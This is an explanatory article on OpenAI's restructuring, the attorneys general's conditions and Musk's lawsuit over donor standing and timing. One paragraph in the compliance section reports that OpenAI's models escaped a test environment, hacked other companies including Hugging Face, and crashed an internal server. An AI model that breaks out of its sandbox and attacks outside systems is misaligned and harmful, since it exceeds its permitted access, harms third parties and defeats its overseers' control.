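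Delaware wanted at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to be off the PBC's board within a year. The other directors could sit on both boards, with annual training on their separate duties. The PBC's chief compliance officer helps provide that training, which is a strange choice because the training is meant to teach directors to be independent of the PBC.

Experts and advocates told CalMatters that there are many ways the for-profit could still end up making the decisions. In May, OpenAI had responded to its critics in a letter to Bonta, writing that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations and that many of their arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". The letter predates the October terms, so it does not address objections to them.

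Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the deal with. The attorneys general got much more than the December 2024 plan offered. Not For Private Gain points out that the plan gave the nonprofit no explicit connection to AI safety. The critics also compare the deal with the structure OpenAI already had, under which the nonprofit managed the business. That structure is the better baseline for a charity, because the nonprofit's directors had to justify giving up what it already held, and it had never been obliged to accept the December plan.

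### Checking compliance in 2026

Anyone can check where OpenAI is headquartered, who sits on its boards and whether it publishes the annual progress report that the agreement requires. Neither the contract behind the safety committee's approval right nor the agreement on what the PBC provides to the nonprofit is public. Much of the checking therefore falls to the attorneys general, who are entitled to meet regularly with both organizations.

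The fullest public assessment of the conditions comes from Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring. In September 2026 it rated OpenAI compliant or presumed compliant on most points, though "presumed" often means only that it had seen no sign of a breach.

The coalition's most serious doubt is whether OpenAI puts its mission first. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked at least one other company. The main victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The coalition rates the company "potentially noncompliant".

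This is better evidence of carelessness than of a breach. The condition limits what the PBC's directors may consider, and nothing in the coalition's account shows that a director considered profit, or even that the decision reached the board. Proving a breach would probably require board minutes or internal emails, which an attorney general, unlike a coalition of advocates, could demand.

The evidence that the safety committee has used its powers is firmer. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models without pushback, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. That is encouraging, but he did not explain what was wrong with the models, and the coalition could not tell whether anyone had informed the committee of the earlier escapes.

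OpenAI delayed addressing the overlap between its nonprofit and PBC boards. In July 2026 it added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers, and the PBC's board decides which of its own members count as independent. In September, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

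The critics' October report card lists Christiano as one of two directors who sat only on the nonprofit's board, which satisfies the condition as Delaware announced it. California's agreement, however, calls for a "current" nonprofit director, besides Kolter, to serve only on that board. If "current" means someone who was already a director when the parties signed in October 2025, Christiano does not count. That reading would be pedantic, and even the coalition's own summary of the condition omits the word. Someone who has never sat on the company's board is also arguably a better check on the company than a director who has just left its board.

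The nonprofit still held its Class N shares in September, and the coalition knew of no changes to the PBC's charter. The main test of the nonprofit's power over the board will be the public offering, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. A company that goes public has to file its charter with the securities regulator, so anyone will be able to check whether that power survives.

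The Foundation's $167 billion in assets is less useful for judging compliance, since no condition sets a minimum for its spending. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to the tax filing cited on Slashdot, but it had held its new shares for only about two months of that year. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about 0.6% of the $167 billion. The coalition contrasts the Foundation's spending with the 5% that private foundations must pay out. That rule does not bind the OpenAI Foundation, which is not a private foundation, but the comparison shows how slowly it is spending its assets.

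In September the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and the nonprofit had no chief executive. The October agreement requires the PBC to give the nonprofit reasonable staff and services for free, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. The nonprofit's directors can therefore get staff for the safety committee if it lacks them. But their chair, Bret Taylor, may not see the need. He testified at the Musk trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization", the role that the abandoned December 2024 plan had given it.

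## Who can sue to enforce a charity's promises

California's attorney general has promised not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, and Delaware's has finished reviewing it. If neither sues, anyone else who wants to would need standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Very few people have standing to sue a charity.

### The general rule and its exceptions

Traditionally, only the attorney general can enforce a charity's obligations. Donors no longer own the money they gave, and have usually taken a tax deduction for it. The public has the real interest, but it is too large to act as a plaintiff, and in OpenAI's case it includes all of humanity. If anyone who disliked a charity's decisions could sue, the charity would have to spend donations on lawyers.

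The California Supreme Court loosened the rule in *Holt* (1964) by letting a charity's trustees sue too, partly because leaving all enforcement to the attorney general was impractical. The court still wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation", but it was mainly worried about suits by the general public, since trustees are few and already responsible for running the charity. Gonzalez Rogers (2026), the federal judge in Musk's case, recounts this history in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

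The exceptions are now narrow. A director can sue only while serving on the board. A donor who reserved a right in the gift agreement can also sue. In a 2005 case, the court let a donor sue over a chair in heart and chest surgery that the donor had endowed at UCLA. Under the gift's terms, the money would go to another medical school if UCLA broke the conditions. A charitable trust is an enforceable obligation to use property for a charitable purpose. Someone with a "special interest" in such a trust can sue, though courts have never defined precisely who qualifies. Finally, the attorney general can give a private person, called a relator, permission to sue.

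Musk had no easy way to establish standing. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018, and he had no written gift agreement. He applied unsuccessfully to become a relator, according to the motion for summary judgment that OpenAI (2025) filed in October 2025.

Mayer's proposed reforms would sometimes allow certain groups, including substantial donors, to sue. Musk gave enough to count as one, but Mayer does not appear to have written about Musk's case.

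### What Musk gave, and on what terms

Musk first sued in state court in February 2024 and dropped that case in June, the day before a hearing. In August he filed a new case in federal court, which grew to 26 claims. He listed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a defendant because Bonta had not responded to Musk's efforts to add him as a plaintiff, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

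Sources disagree about how much Musk donated. Fortune (2025) reports that his lawyer put the figure at about $45 million, and The Republic gives $40 million plus four Teslas. Gonzalez Rogers puts it at about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020. Her figure is the best because it comes from the payment evidence and neither side disputed the amount. The value of four cars can't explain the $7 million gap between her figure and the lawyer's. OpenAI reported about $133 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020, so Musk supplied nearly 29% of its donations.

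Musk offered emails as evidence in place of a gift agreement. In September 2017, during an argument about control and funding, he told his co-founders to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Sam Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". Greg Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who worked for Musk.

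Brockman's private notes, which came out during the lawsuit, are more damaging. That November he wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if they became a "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". The notes are good evidence that Brockman misled Musk. They are weaker evidence of a charitable trust, because that depends on the terms Musk attached to his gifts, and Musk had made most of those gifts before the September exchange.

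At trial, Musk admitted that no contract set the terms of his donation. He had relied on OpenAI's mission and charter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said. Most donors probably think the same way, but this is legally risky because a gift for a charity's general purposes may not create a trust that the donor can enforce.

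### The refused injunction

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion before trial. A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that he will probably win, and she called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. She found the emails "highly suggestive" but insufficient, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

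Commentators disagreed about what had stopped the judge. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What the headlines miss about the latest decision*, treated Musk's standing as a key obstacle, and in 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, Chan Loui also saw it as the continuing problem. Another post, *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, disputed that reading and was closer to the ruling. In a footnote, the judge had accepted Musk's standing as a settlor, the person who creates a trust, at least for that stage of the case, but she doubted whether a trust existed.

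She had much less doubt about the public interest. She wrote that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm" (quoted in Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction*, 2025). She offered Musk a fast trial that autumn, but it did not begin until April 2026.

Musk and Zilis had also brought derivative claims, which are made on the nonprofit's behalf, so any money won goes to the organization. The judge dismissed them, the last in May 2025. On the self-dealing claim, *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer 2025) reports that neither plaintiff was still involved with OpenAI. The derivative claims were the closest to the public's complaint that directors had failed in their duties to the charity. The case that went forward was about what OpenAI owed Musk as a donor.

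### The January 2026 ruling on standing

OpenAI tried again to end the case before trial. It mainly argued that donors cannot enforce a charitable trust unless they have kept an interest in the property. In its 1959 summary of trust law, the American Law Institute had stated explicitly that settlors, the people who create trusts, could not sue. In the 2012 version, it stated that they could. OpenAI argued that no California court had adopted the change, and that a federal court must apply state law as it stands. Gonzalez Rogers answered that California courts treat the newer version as an update of the older one, and that the UCLA donor had been able to sue even before the newer version appeared.

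OpenAI had a point. The cases she cited show that California judges consult the 2012 version in general, but none of them is a state court ruling that any settlor can sue. The UCLA donor also had a written agreement specifying what would happen to the money. But she was right that the money would never have gone back to that donor, so the case fits poorly with OpenAI's theory that donors need a right to get their gift back.

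OpenAI also objected that Musk had not given it the money directly. He had donated through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that takes donations for a new project until the project gets its own tax exemption, and later through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up legal control, keeping only the right to advise where the money goes. The judge held that giving indirectly did not deprive Musk of standing, especially as the funds had followed his advice. She reasoned that a large share of charitable trusts would otherwise become harder to enforce.

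OpenAI also argued that Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust, covers only charities incorporated in California. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because OpenAI has its main office, activities and charitable assets there, and her ruling on this point matters beyond Musk's case.

She therefore found that Musk had standing as a settlor, through a special interest, and under section 5142. But Musk was a settlor only if his gifts had created a trust, which depended on whether he had required OpenAI to stay open-source and nonprofit. She left that question for trial. If the jury had found that he set no such terms, it would also have removed much of the basis for his standing.

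### The solicitation statute

Musk also argued that a trust existed under section 17510.8 of California's Business and Professions Code, which concerns charities that solicit donations. He argued that it required them to use the money for the declared purposes. If soliciting a gift was enough to create a trust, he would not need to prove that he had attached his own terms.

Musk and OpenAI filed briefs on this in April 2026, during the trial. Musk argued that OpenAI's requests fell "squarely within the scope of the statute" and that he could enforce his rights as the person it had solicited, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). OpenAI replied that the theory had "no legal or factual basis" and that the judge should not put it to the jury.

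OpenAI had given fuller reasons in its October motion. It argued that the section creates no new right to sue because, by its own terms, it is "declarative of existing trust law principles". Federal district courts in California had ruled at least twice that only the attorney general or an authorized relator can enforce duties under the section. The law also exempts fundraising appeals within a charity's membership, and Musk had admitted to being a member of OpenAI until February 2018.

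OpenAI had the stronger argument. A charity can have a duty to use solicited money properly even if not every donor can sue to enforce it, and one co-founder asking another for money is not much like a public appeal. Gonzalez Rogers did not decide the question in January, when she found standing on other grounds. It is unconfirmed whether she let the jury consider it, but the verdict did not depend on it.

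### The verdict of May 18, 2026

Musk changed the remedies he sought shortly before the trial. In January he had asked for more than $100 billion from the nonprofit, payable to himself, according to a filing by OpenAI (2026). On April 7 he asked instead for the gains to go back to the charity, for Altman's removal and for a reversal of the recapitalization. OpenAI objected that a claim to recover money for the nonprofit was derivative, and the judge had already dismissed the derivative claims. If OpenAI was right, Musk could seek the charity's money for himself but could not recover money on its behalf. OpenAI added that in California only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general can seek a director's removal.

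Musk dropped his fraud claims just before jury selection, leaving his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Microsoft also faced a claim that it had aided the breach.

On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision was Gonzalez Rogers's, but she accepted its finding the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. *AI safety cannot be one man's job* (Gadinis, 2026) reports that she said she would have dismissed the case herself. She ruled that both claims "are dismissed as untimely".

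The deadline depended on when Musk discovered, or should have discovered, what OpenAI was doing. He had two years to sue for unjust enrichment, so that claim was late if the discovery date was before August 2022. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk himself wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that he only understood in 2023. In his favor, there was no evidence that Altman had told him that the investors' profit cap exceeded $250 billion, or that "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property had moved to the business.

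The jury considered timing first, as the verdict form required, and never reached the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). No court has therefore decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI breached one. The jury's finding on timing was about what Musk knew, so it doesn't show that an attorney general would be too late to sue. The trial was also a poor test of the October 2025 deal, because Musk's own expert on nonprofits testified that his concern was with earlier restructurings.

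Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It is unconfirmed whether he has filed it or whether the judge has entered a final written judgment. He would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court considered the merits. OpenAI could also defend its win by arguing that he never had standing. That argument might lead to a ruling with more authority than Gonzalez Rogers's, which other courts do not have to follow.

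### Should more donors be able to sue?

ProMarket's *Does Elon Musk’s Lawsuit Against OpenAI Have Merit* (2024) called Musk "surely the wrong person" to bring this case but said it was unclear whether anyone else would. Both points have held up fairly well. The attorneys general did act, but they negotiated instead of suing, and their offices have so few staff that most charities will never get the attention OpenAI did.

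The lawsuit also produced evidence that the public probably would not have seen otherwise, including Brockman's notes and a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. It may have affected the outcome too. In March 2025, according to Meyer, UCLA law professor Michael Dorff called the pending trial "a pretty big impediment" to the conversion. Two months later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general claim credit for that, and their influence can't be separated from the lawsuit's.

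But Musk owned a competitor, had bid for the nonprofit's assets, and for months wanted the charity to pay him personally. OpenAI called the case part of a "pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. A defendant would be expected to say that, but a very wealthy rival is the kind of plaintiff the traditional rule is meant to keep out. A private plaintiff can also waste a good claim. Musk waited to sue, and a three-week trial ended without resolving the question that mattered to the public.

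Musk told the jury that a verdict allowing people to "loot a charity" would destroy charitable giving in America, as quoted in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*. This seems exaggerated. A large donor can avoid most of Musk's difficulties with a written agreement that states the terms of the gift and what happens if the charity breaks them. Small donors can't negotiate such an agreement, but they are also unlikely to pay for a lawsuit.

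The case for limited donor suits, along the lines Mayer suggests, is still stronger than the case for leaving all enforcement to the state. These suits would be safer if any money recovered had to go to the charity, which would remove the worst incentive in Musk's case. But directors are better placed to sue than donors, because they see the board's papers and can act before a deadline passes. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and would be suing over their own decisions. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano don't sit on the company's board, and if Gonzalez Rogers is right that section 5142 covers OpenAI, either of them could sue without an attorney general's permission.
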